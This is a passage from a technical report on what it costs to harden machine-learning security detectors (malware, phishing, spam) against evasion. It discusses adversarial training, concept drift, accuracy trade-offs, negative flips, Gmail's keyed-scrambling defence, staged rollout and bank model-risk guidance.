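Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how much the features cost to change, not on the type of model. Their formal result is that if a given share of detected sites can evade a classifier with a single change of the cheapest kind, at least that share can evade it for the cost of that change. This is close to true by definition. The result doesn't rule out training a model that relies less on the cheap features, and they did not test adversarial training.

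Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, show that such training can work. They rated the cost of raising and of lowering each feature of a Twitter spam link separately, since the two often differ. With malware, for example, an attacker can easily remove a signature but can't easily add one from Microsoft. Their method uses these costs to choose each split in a decision tree. The total cost of evading their best model was 10.6 times that of evading an ordinarily trained one.

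The method also avoids producing attacks, which matters for trees because the strongest exact attack can take up to an hour per example. Faster attacks exist, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one of them made the model more vulnerable to attacks based on a different measure of the size of a change.

Attackers' costs also change over time, so estimates of them need checking against recent cases. Allagan and colleagues treat a domain's age as something attackers can hardly manipulate, because the median phishing campaign lasts less than a day. But in the emails that Boulila and colleagues studied, attackers had registered the domain a median of 24 days before sending the message. Of 522 domains, 102 were more than 90 days old, the age at which several security firms stop treating a domain as new. Some of those were legitimate sites that attackers had taken over.

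### Cheap attacks on feature values and realistic attacks

A feature-value attack changes the numbers that the model receives, while a realistic attack changes the object itself, which changes the numbers in turn. The difference matters because many combinations of numbers correspond to no real object. If a botnet detector uses the number of connections, the total bytes and the bytes per connection, then the number of connections times the bytes per connection must equal the total bytes, but a feature-value attack such as PGD ignores this. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an attacker adding an object to a PDF while the file supposedly gets smaller.

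Realistic attacks also take more engineering than PGD, which comes with standard software libraries. Someone has to find changes that an attacker could make, that keep the malicious behaviour, and that survive the detector's preprocessing. Much of this work is trial and error because the detector's numerical features usually can't be converted back into a file. Testing malware also requires an isolated machine.

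Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on attacks that take little computation to generate protects against realistic ones. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy measured under the realistic attack.

| Task | Cheap attack, seconds each | Realistic attack, seconds each | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy after cheap training | Accuracy after realistic training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
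| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.15 | 0.70 | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Film reviews | 0.15 | 0.70 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | 0.002 | 45.3 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, the cheap attack fully substituted for the expensive one, but it gave only partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Producing four times as many cheap examples did not help with text or malware, so spending the savings on more examples would not make up for the weaker protection.

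They argue that an easier-to-produce attack helps when it moves examples in the same direction as the realistic one and about as far. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the botnet attacks scored 0.88 to 0.97 and the malware attacks 0.39. Both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent from port 443. But a similar direction isn't enough, since the text attacks scored about 0.9 and still left a large gap. The easier text attack misspells words, while the realistic one substitutes synonyms and produces a wider range of sentences.

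Two details affect how far these results generalize. The "realistic" botnet attack also works on feature values, using gradients and a set of rules about valid traffic, so it closely resembles PGD and is an easy case. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a substitute neural network. That may explain part of PGD's failure but can't explain all of it, because a second attack that needs no gradients and obeys rules about valid feature values did no better. That attack took 36 seconds per example, and an operator could easily spend that time and gain nothing.

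Tong and colleagues had more success when they added rules to the attacks used in training. They tested four PDF malware detectors against EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and checks the results in a sandbox. Training on attacks that change only feature values, which are easier to generate, worked for the two detectors that look at a file's metadata and content, but was inadequate for the two that look at its internal structure. They then identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious behaviour, and barred the feature-value attacks from changing them. With this restriction, training on feature-value attacks was effective for the structural detectors as well.

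The rules in the failed malware attack described what makes a Windows file valid, while the PDF rules described what the malware needs to do harm. That may be why the PDF rules worked better, though the file types and models also differed. In the PDF tests, detectors trained only on EvadeML, a realistic attack, were fragile against other realistic attacks, while detectors trained on attacks that changed feature values but left the conserved features unchanged held up against all of them.

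An operator can settle the question for a particular service with a pilot that produces a few hundred realistic attacks, trains one copy of the model on cheap attacks, and measures how many of the realistic ones that copy catches. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if cheap attacks bring no improvement at a small scale, they will bring none at a larger scale.

### The general retraining loop

PGD training builds attacks into each weight update, which requires a neural network. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a loop that works with any learning algorithm and any attack:

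1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Attack the current classifier with every malicious example in the training data.
3. Add the altered examples that succeed, unless they are already in the data, and keep those from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain on the enlarged data and return to step 2, stopping when an attack round produces nothing new.

In Li and Vorobeychik's tests on spam and handwritten digits (*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, 2018), the retraining loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. Retraining once is much less useful, because the attacker responds to the new model. Li and Vorobeychik say that neither periodic retraining on new data nor a single round with synthetic attacks gives much robustness.

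The loop comes with a guarantee. Let β stand for the final classifier's parameters, L_R for its ordinary training loss on the enlarged data, and L_A for its loss on the original data after every malicious example has evaded as well as it can. Then, when the loop stops,

$$L_A(\beta) \le L_R(\beta).$$

This is because, if the last round produced nothing new, the enlarged data already contain the best attack on the final classifier for each malicious example. The loss on the right therefore includes all of the loss on the left, plus the loss on the originals and on older attacks. By training on the enlarged data, the operator lowers an upper bound on the loss under attack.

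This guarantee holds only for the training data and only if the attack in step 2 is as good as the real attacker's, which an approximate search such as PGD can't ensure. Operators may also want to drop or down-weight some of the added examples to restore the original balance of malicious and legitimate files, but doing so voids the guarantee.

The time needed to produce the attacks is the number of malicious examples times the number of rounds times the seconds per attack. For 10,000 files, 10 rounds and the 45.3-second attack, that is 1,258 hours, or about 52 days on one machine. PGD would take a little over three minutes. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen suggest clustering similar malicious examples, which reduces both the number of rounds and the number of examples added in each. If 1,000 representatives could replace the 10,000 files, the time would fall to 126 hours.

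### A malware detector updated every month

Malware changes while the operator hardens the model, but the loop treats it as fixed. This change over time in a model's inputs is called concept drift, and it makes an old model less accurate. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026), Li, Akil and Bertino measured the cost of hardening a model that also has to keep up with drift.

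Their detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month, the operator retrains it on 500 newly labelled files and a fixed set of old files, whose malware dates from March to May 2024. Retraining also trains the network to represent old and new files similarly, so that what it learned from the old files still applies. Each update uses labels from one month and is tested on malware from the next. The five update windows run from July–August to November–December.

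The study compared nine models. One had no defence, six used PGD (three variants, each with a small and a large limit on the changes), and two used MalGuise. MalGuise is a realistic attack that reroutes a program's function calls through added code that does nothing. It searches for the calls whose rerouting lowers the detector's score most. In both the PGD and MalGuise groups, some models trained on attacked versions of only the new files, and others on attacked versions of the old files too.

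The table shows averages over the five windows, and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% where these apply. Attack success is the share of initially detected malware that evades detection after the attack.

| Training attacks | Hours per update | Success of large-limit PGD | Success of MalGuise | Detection of unaltered malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.24 | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
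| PGD, small limit, new files | 0.71 | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| PGD, small limit, old and new | 0.90 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, small limit, old and new, second variant | 1.08 | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% |
| PGD, large limit, new files | 0.71 | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% |
| PGD, large limit, old and new | 0.90 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| PGD, large limit, old and new, second variant | 1.08 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% |
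| MalGuise, new files | 0.76 | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new | 18.40 | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Using PGD attacks made an update take 3 to 4.5 times as many hours as it did with no defence. Using MalGuise on only the new files led to about the same increase, and two-thirds of the 0.76 hours went on producing attacks. Attacking the old files as well raised the total to 18.40 hours, nearly 77 times as many as with no defence, and 17.66 of those hours went on producing attacks on old files. Training itself took 0.22 hours, slightly less than with no defence.

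The 17.66 hours is elapsed time with 30 workers running in parallel, so it understates the total work. The old training set contains about 3,000 malicious files, which works out to about 21 seconds per file. At that rate, a service with a million old malicious files would need about 240 days per update on the same equipment.

For PGD, attacking the old files was worth the extra time, because with the small limit it cut the success of small-limit attacks from 28.6% to 3.2%. It was not worthwhile for MalGuise, where the extra 17.6 hours lowered attack success by two points but also lowered detection of unaltered malware by 39 points. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute this to MalGuise's changes being specific to each program, so attacks on old files do little to help the model classify new ones, and they displace the clean examples it needs.

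Hardening a model against one attack did not protect it against the other. PGD still got every file past the models hardened with MalGuise. Against MalGuise, the PGD-trained models scored within a few points of the undefended one, a difference well within the month-to-month variation. PGD changes every pixel of the image slightly, while MalGuise makes large changes in a few places.

Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive and the attacker runs MalGuise on all of them. By a rough calculation, the undefended model catches about 612, the model trained on attacked new files 664, and the model trained on attacked old and new files 303. If none of the files are attacked, they catch 703, 700 and 313. The second model is therefore worth the half hour it takes per update, while the third is worse than the undefended model in both cases.

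The attack rates in that calculation are probably too low. To compare models fairly, Li, Akil and Bertino attacked only malware that all nine models detected, which left between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and threshold. Because one of the nine detects so little, these were the easiest files to recognise. MalGuise's low success rate against the undefended model also seems to depend on that network's design. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, which reads raw bytes. An operator should first measure attack success on its own undefended model, because a defence may help much more or much less than it did here.

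### Labels and repeated hardening

Drift makes hardening a recurring task. In most months of this dataset, between 35% and 50% of malware families had not appeared the month before. Each update changes the model, so attacks produced against last month's version become somewhat less effective, as Gupta and colleagues found within a single training run. In the monthly study, each round of hardening also starts from a newly adapted model with no defence, so the operator has to repeat it at every update. Twelve updates would take about 3 hours in total without a defence, 9 with MalGuise on new files and 221 with MalGuise on all files.

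Some operators use a drift detector, a separate model that warns when incoming files no longer resemble the training data, to decide when to retrain or what to label. Attackers can target the detector too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) finds that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone doesn't show how the two models will behave together under attack.

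New labels are also expensive, because labelling malware takes either an expert who can reverse-engineer it or a slow sandbox run. Li, Akil and Bertino settled on 500 labels per update because with fewer, the threshold needed for a low false-positive rate approached 1 and the detector rejected most inputs. Altered copies of known malware don't need new labelling, because they keep the original label as long as they still work.

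Published labelling costs in dollars are hard to find, but two of the phishing studies report workloads. At the five companies that Boulila and colleagues studied, employees reported about 14,000 emails a month, and a security expert examined each one. About 500 were malicious, 61% were spam and 35% were legitimate, so experts examined 28 emails for every malicious one they confirmed. If a check takes five minutes and an analyst costs $60 an hour (both made-up numbers), the checks cost $70,000 a month, or $140 per malicious email.

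Clustering can greatly reduce the work of labelling. Ji and colleagues grouped 6.1 million screenshots by appearance and kept the 6,885 clusters with more than 20 members. Two researchers each labelled three screenshots per cluster and then settled their disagreements. This took about 41,000 inspections and produced a final set of 2.16 million labelled screenshots, or one inspection for every 52 screenshots. But the method ignores small clusters, where a new evasion trick is likely to show up first.

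At the same made-up prices, 500 labels would cost about $2,500 per update, while the computing for the most expensive update in the malware study would cost about $37 at $2 an hour. But the undefended detector needs the same 500 labels, so most of that money goes to keeping up with drift rather than resisting evasion. Hardening adds only the labelling needed to find new tricks to reproduce in training, and these tricks can be rare. The faulty QR codes appeared in 35 of the roughly 140,000 emails that employees reported over ten months.

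## Estimating the cost of lost accuracy and of releasing a changed model

An operator pays for computing, attacks and labels before a hardened model goes into service. After that, lost accuracy costs money every day in proportion to traffic, and for a large service this cost can easily exceed the training bill. Releasing a changed model also takes work, because customers and other systems rely on how the old one behaved.

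### What a small rise in errors costs

Suppose the attachment service scans 10 million files a day, and the hardened model raises one more false alarm per 10,000 files, or 1,000 more a day. If an analyst spends five minutes on each at $60 an hour, the same made-up prices as before, the extra work costs $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. By comparison, the fuller training estimate for this service was $8,640 per release. A service that blocks files automatically avoids the cost of analysts, but its customers have to track down invoices it wrongly blocked.

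The operator could instead raise the threshold until the false-positive rate returns to its previous level, but the classifier would then detect less malware. If 1% of the 10 million files are malicious, a drop of one percentage point in the detection rate means 1,000 more missed malicious files a day.

Hardening can still be worthwhile if it catches enough of the files that attackers have altered. Let q be the share of malicious files altered to evade the model, G the gain in detection on those files, and C the loss in detection on the others, all at the same false-positive rate. Hardening catches more malware overall only if

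$$q\,G > (1-q)\,C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{C}{C+G}.$$

If the gain is 20 points and the loss is 1 point, the operator breaks even when attackers alter about 5% of malicious files. If the loss is 5 points, the break-even share rises to 20%. Most operators don't know this share for their own traffic, so they should estimate it before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

### Why hardened models do worse on ordinary inputs

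Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the TRADES method and split a model's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that the model gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary with a permitted change. Ordinary training is designed to reduce only the natural error. Adversarial training also moves the boundary away from the training examples, but where legitimate and malicious examples lie close together, there may not be enough room between them to move it away from both.

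TRADES turns this into a training objective with an adjustable weight, which *SORA* (2026) writes as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. D_KL measures how much the model's output changes when an attacker alters the input. Raising 1/λ, which is usually 6 on CIFAR-10, makes the model more consistent under attack but lowers its clean accuracy. This gives the operator some control over the trade-off, but trying a new value requires another adversarial training run, unlike trying a new threshold.

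Another explanation concerns the features a model relies on. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) summarises work by Ilyas and colleagues on features that help to classify clean inputs but that small changes can reverse. The free security certificate in the phishing benchmark is one such feature. It helps to identify phishing sites whose owners haven't bothered to get one, but a model that resists evasion has to rely on it less.

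Making a classifier resist evasion can lower its accuracy. Suppose one feature that attackers can't change gives the right answer for 95% of files, while a hundred weak features that they can easily change give the right answer for 99% when combined. Ordinary training favours the weak features and reaches 99%, but an attacker can defeat the model by shifting them all slightly. A model that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without an attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) proves that such a trade-off can arise even in simple settings.

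Part of the lost accuracy may also come from assuming too strong an attacker. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) found that the usual limit of 8 brightness levels was too large for some CIFAR-10 images, which reduced accuracy, and needlessly small for others. Its method gives each image its own limit, with smaller limits for images close to another class. In malware detection, a defender who assumes that attackers can change features they can't would similarly lose accuracy by defending against impossible attacks.

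### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inevitable. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) lists several papers concluding that it is, including Dohmatob's "no free lunch" result, which shows this under mild assumptions about the data. Nakkiran instead attributes the trade-off to models that are too simple to be both accurate and robust, which suggests that larger models might avoid it. On the other side, some researchers attribute the lost accuracy to training methods that fail to keep the model's output stable around each input, or to models that generalise poorly from their training data. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes work by Stutz and colleagues, who distinguish altered inputs that still resemble real data from those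 that don't, and reject the idea that robustness and accuracy must conflict.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the permitted changes can make inputs from different classes look the same. Small changes to photographs mostly can't, since people still recognise the object, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible. In security, an attacker can sometimes give a malicious file exactly the same feature values as a legitimate one. No model that uses only those features can then classify both files correctly, however it is trained, though better features might make this possible.

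To reduce the loss of accuracy, Wang and colleagues train one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, and regularly average their weights into a shared model. They report a better balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images than earlier methods achieved. They also note that training against one type of change often weakens a model against other types. A defender who faces several kinds of attacker may therefore lose accuracy and still be vulnerable to some of them.

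### How much accuracy published models lose

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 published models. The loss in the table is the average difference in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one with the same or a closely related architecture. The last column applies the break-even formula to all inputs, assuming that the ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong.

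| Images and attack limit | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Share of inputs attacked at break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 levels | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 35% |
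| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 15% |

On these averages, adversarial training improves overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit only if attackers alter at least one input in eight. They can't reach that share in a mail stream where one file in a hundred is malicious. An operator might still accept the lower overall accuracy, because missing malware usually does more harm than a false alarm, but the classifier would make more errors on legitimate mail.

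The averages include old and weak models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% of images under attack. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many errors on them. Only two robust models beat the ordinary model that Bunzel matched them with, each by less than half a percentage point.

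About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points across the four rows. Bunzel also took the ordinary models' scores from published sources instead of training them the same way as the robust ones, so the loss for any single model is uncertain.

Before training, an operator can set a limit on how much clean accuracy a model may lose. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) set a limit of 5 points for two models that work out where a photograph was taken by finding a matching image. With plain adversarial training, every version of both models exceeded that limit. The paper's gentler method stayed within it and reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack. Plain adversarial training eventually peaked higher,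 at 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook the gentler method only after losing 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) also found the trade-off in malware detectors, across several models and defences. In Li and colleagues' monthly malware study, defences lowered detection of unaltered malware by up to 39 points.

### Gmail's choice between robustness and accuracy

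Google had to weigh these costs for Magika, Gmail's file-type router. According to Google figures quoted by Nasr and colleagues, Magika improved file-type identification by 12% over the earlier rules and let specialised AI scanners check 11% more files. Removing it would therefore have weakened ordinary malware detection, but keeping it unchanged would have left Gmail open to the 13-byte attack.

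Nasr and colleagues first assumed that Google would keep the production model private while leaving the original public. They then tested several ways to make the private model differ from the public one, against attackers who could train their own substitutes.

| Defence | Effect on clean accuracy | Result against the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining with different random settings | Little or none | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one substitute; much higher with many substitutes |
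| A different network design | Little or none | Harder with one substitute; easier with several varied ones |
| Reading different parts of the file | Little or none | Above 90% success with enough substitutes |
| Adversarial training | From 99% to 97%, then below 90% | Near 100% success once the attacker exceeds the limit used in training |
| Making the public model's gradients differ from the private one's | Little or none | Works at first; weakens as the attacker trains more substitutes |
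| Scrambling the input with a secret key | Small, with one round of scrambling | 20% success with 50 changed bytes and 512 substitutes |

Adversarial training used clean files and attacked copies together to train the private model. Accuracy on clean files was 99% without attacked copies in training. It fell to 97% when the model was trained against an attacker who could change 10 bytes, and below 90% at 15 bytes. At 10 million files a day, a two-point drop would mean 200,000 more misidentified files a day. The real number could differ considerably, because the test files included ten of each of 113 types, while common types dominate real mail. A misidentified file may go to a scanner that can't check it properly, though it isn't necessarily a false alarm.

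The team did not pursue adversarial training further. Even a small drop in accuracy would affect millions of users, and attackers could regain much of their success by training their substitute models the same way.

Google instead deployed the keyed scrambling defence, which applies one round of the AES encryption standard to blocks of 16 bytes and adds less than a microsecond per file. The model still had to be retrained, but without using attacks in the training. Full encryption would use more rounds and make similar files look completely different, leaving the model little to learn from. In the tests, accuracy dropped significantly as the number of rounds increased.

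Attackers' success fell from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes, partly because the first attackers had full access to the model and the second didn't. But attackers with many substitutes did nearly as well against an ordinary private model as with full access, so most of the drop probably comes from the scrambling.

An attacker could still defeat the defence by obtaining the model and its key, or by sending many queries to the real system. Random changes also cause some errors when they alter many bytes. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to stop the router from being the weakest part of the system, and the result is good by that standard. The defence reduces accuracy far less than adversarial training does and protects better against the attacker they expected, although Google still had to release a changed model.

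### New errors on files the old model handled

A new model can be more accurate on average and still get some inputs wrong that the old one got right. Researchers call these errors negative flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives the rate over N test files as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i \;\text{and}\; f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i\big).$$

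The indicator 1(·) equals one when the old model was right and the new one is wrong, and zero otherwise. For malware, the same paper calls such an error a security regression, because attackers can reuse old malware, or change it slightly, once a detector no longer recognises it.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven published robust models for CIFAR-10, numbered from least to most robust. They replaced one model with another and counted negative flips, the images that the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong, both without an attack and under a fresh attack on each model. All the updates below improve average accuracy both with and without an attack.

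| Update | Error on clean images | Newly wrong, clean | Error under attack | Newly wrong, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 to model 5 | 12.97% to 12.89% | 4.09% | 44.15% to 40.65% | 5.40% |
| Model 3 to model 5 | 14.66% to 12.89% | 3.34% | 41.55% to 40.65% | 6.30% |
| Model 5 to model 7 | 12.89% to 10.31% | 2.39% | 40.65% to 36.70% | 4.95% |
| Model 6 to model 7 | 14.68% to 10.31% | 1.35% | 39.45% to 36.70% | 4.00% |

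In the top row, the clean error rate barely changes, but 4.09% of images go from correct to incorrect under the new model and 4.17% go from incorrect to correct. An operator who compared only the average error rates would see almost no difference, while customers would notice errors on files the service used to handle correctly.

These models came from different research teams and often had different designs, so a monthly update of a single detector would probably change fewer verdicts. But even a hundredth of the rate in the top row would produce about 4,000 newly wrong verdicts a day for a detector that scans 10 million files daily.

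Training can reduce negative flips. One method fine-tunes the new model to imitate the old one wherever the old one was right. It reduced new errors on clean images but often destroyed the robustness the update was meant to add. In one case, error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. Angioni and colleagues therefore also apply the idea to attacked images. For the update from model 1 to model 5, their method cut new errors from 4.09% to 2.52% on clean images and from 5.40% to 4.55% under attack. Most of the new errors remain, and the method takes another 12 epochs of adversarial training, although each attack needs only one step.

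The operator has to test for such errors before releasing the new model, so that customers aren't the first to find them. In this regression testing, the operator scores a stored set of files with both models, and analysts examine the files on which the models disagree. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the set needs about 400,000 legitimate files for a rise of 0.01 percentage points to exceed twice the standard error of the measured rate. The 1,130 files in the Gmail tests were enough to reveal a fall from 99% to 97%, but too few to reveal a change of 0.01 points.

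Files that many customers use also need a separate test. The detector that Raff and colleagues would have preferred based on overall results failed on all 58 of their business documents. Regression tests should include attacks too, because, as *More Is Never Less* (2026) points out, a malware detector's robustness may change every time the operator retrains it.

### Thresholds and systems that depend on the score

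A score of 0.90 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.90 from the old one. If the operator keeps the same threshold, the false-positive rate can change even when the new model ranks files as well as the old one did. In late 2024, Microsoft recalibrated the scores its email filter gives to bulk senders, which made existing thresholds slightly stricter. It raised the threshold in its standard preset from 6 to 7 and told administrators to adjust their own settings. When a service has thousands of business customers, thousands of settings need checking, and the provider can't see many of them.

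Some robust models don't let operators control false alarms in the usual way, by adjusting the decision threshold. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors and set thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 1%, but they couldn't do this for detectors with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. These detectors take a majority vote over noisy copies or separate pieces of a file, and changing how the votes determine the verdict might invalidate the guarantee.

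Other stages of the system also depend on the model. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) describe the typical arrangement in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Signatures take hundredths of a second per file, a model that reads the file takes a fraction of a second, and running the file in a sandbox takes several seconds. The middle model's thresholds determine how many files go to the sandbox. Suppose a hardened model gives less certain scores, so 3% of files go there instead of 2%. At 10 million files a day and five seconds each, the service needs another 139 hours of sandbox time daily. If the operator trains the sandbox model only on files that the earlier stages pass on, that model may need retraining too.

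Dependencies can also be hidden. On November 18, 2025, a failure in a bot detector disrupted much of the traffic that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, carries for its customers. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the detector reads a file listing the model's features, which is replaced every few minutes to keep up with new bots. The software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries that pushed it past this limit, and the program that routes customers' traffic crashed.

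Customers on an older version of that program still received traffic, but every request got a bot score of zero, so those who blocked likely bots turned away many legitimate visitors. The failure also spread to login services, and Cloudflare's email filter lost a source of information about senders, which made its spam detection less accurate. Nobody had retrained or attacked the model. An operator who changes a model's features to resist evasion should therefore find out which programs read them, including those unrelated to detection.

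### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the operator gives the new model a small share of the traffic and increases it if nothing goes wrong. A trial on 1% of the attachment service's traffic covers 100,000 files a day. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the old model would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and a new model with one more false alarm per 10,000 files would raise about 110. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 10, so the trial needs around four days to reveal the difference. Scoring the same files with both models usually reveals it sooner but doubles the scoring work during the trial.

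A bad failure shows up much faster if someone can reverse it. Microsoft's email service had two such failures within a week in April 2025. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that a machine-learning model flagged legitimate Adobe emails as spam for about two days. The day after that ended, a model began sending legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder. According to Digitpatrox, a technology site, Microsoft fixed this by going back to the previous model and announced the fix six days after the problem began. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) reproduces a notice in which Microsoft acknowledged that an earlier change to the model for outgoing mail had also flagged legitimate messages.

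A model hardened against evasion carries the same risk, although none of these reports describes Microsoft hardening its models. Changing the rules around a model also carries this risk. In February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate emails because Microsoft had changed its criteria for identifying suspicious messages to keep up with more sophisticated phishing techniques, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. An operator who changes only thresholds or rules still needs a trial and a way to reverse the change.

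Rollback works quickly only if the old version is ready and the operator knows what to roll back. Cloudflare's first automated test detected the November failure within three minutes, but staff initially suspected an attack. They began restoring the old feature file more than two hours after the failure started and had it in place within another hour.

Cloudflare has since changed its procedures. If its software can't read a new configuration, it now keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through without the check if there is no old one. Cloudflare expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Letting traffic through suits a web service better than a malware scanner, whose operator might prefer to hold unchecked files for a while. InfoQ (2026) reports that a second outage, in December 2025, also followed a configuration change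 that spread across the whole network almost at once, which is another reason to stage changes to settings as carefully as changes to models.

### Revalidation in banking

Fraud detection is subject to more formal checks. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) for large US banks. It replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The regulators also withdrew older material on credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

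The new guidance doesn't require full revalidation after every update. The timing and extent of validation depend partly on the model's purpose and on how often and how much it changes. Validation normally comes before a model's first use and covers its design, assumptions and how its outputs compare with actual outcomes. Objective experts with enough authority to force changes should challenge the work. A hardened fraud model with a new training method and new assumptions about attackers would probably need more scrutiny than one routinely retrained on recent data.

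A bank can also use a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need, provided that it gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A wave of successful evasion could plausibly count as an urgent need.

The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, so the guidance may change again.

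The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that only moves a fraud threshold might therefore not have to treat the threshold rule as a separate model, but it would still have to consider how it uses the model's output. A decision layer that estimates how fraudsters will respond is much harder to exclude, because it relies on its own statistical and economic assumptions.

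### Pricing a release

An operator can estimate the cost of a release by adding three amounts:

- the staff time for tests, threshold changes, approval and the trial
- the extra false alarms per day, times the cost of each, times the days the model stays in service
- the chance of a bad release, times the false alarms per day it would cause, times the cost of each, times the days until rollback

Suppose the attachment service releases a model every month. Each release takes 100 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $10,000. The hardened model raises 1,000 extra false alarms a day at $5 each, which adds $150,000 over 30 days. One release in 50 goes wrong and causes 50,000 false alarms a day until it is rolled back. This risk adds an expected $30,000 to each release if rollback takes six days, but $625 if it takes three hours. All these inputs are made up except the six days, which is about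 how long Microsoft took to announce its fix for the Gmail messages.

With these numbers, lost accuracy costs far more than the rest of the release. A service that already retrains every month to keep up with new malware pays most of the other two amounts anyway, so hardening adds only the extra tests, any increase in the risk of failure, and the hardened model's errors on ordinary files.

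## Setting decisions separately from the model's score

An operator can avoid many of these release costs by changing only the rule that turns the model's scores into actions. That rule is usually a fixed threshold, so attackers can aim to score just below it. Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik proposed a randomized rule in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015). They objected that earlier work on evasion ignored operational limits and considered only rules that always treat the same input the same way.

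Their proposal uses an ordinary model to learn from past data what attackers would like to send. A separate optimisation then chooses the probability q(x) of acting on each possible input x, staying within the operator's budget and assuming that attackers will respond to the rule as profitably as they can.

### An example with three templates

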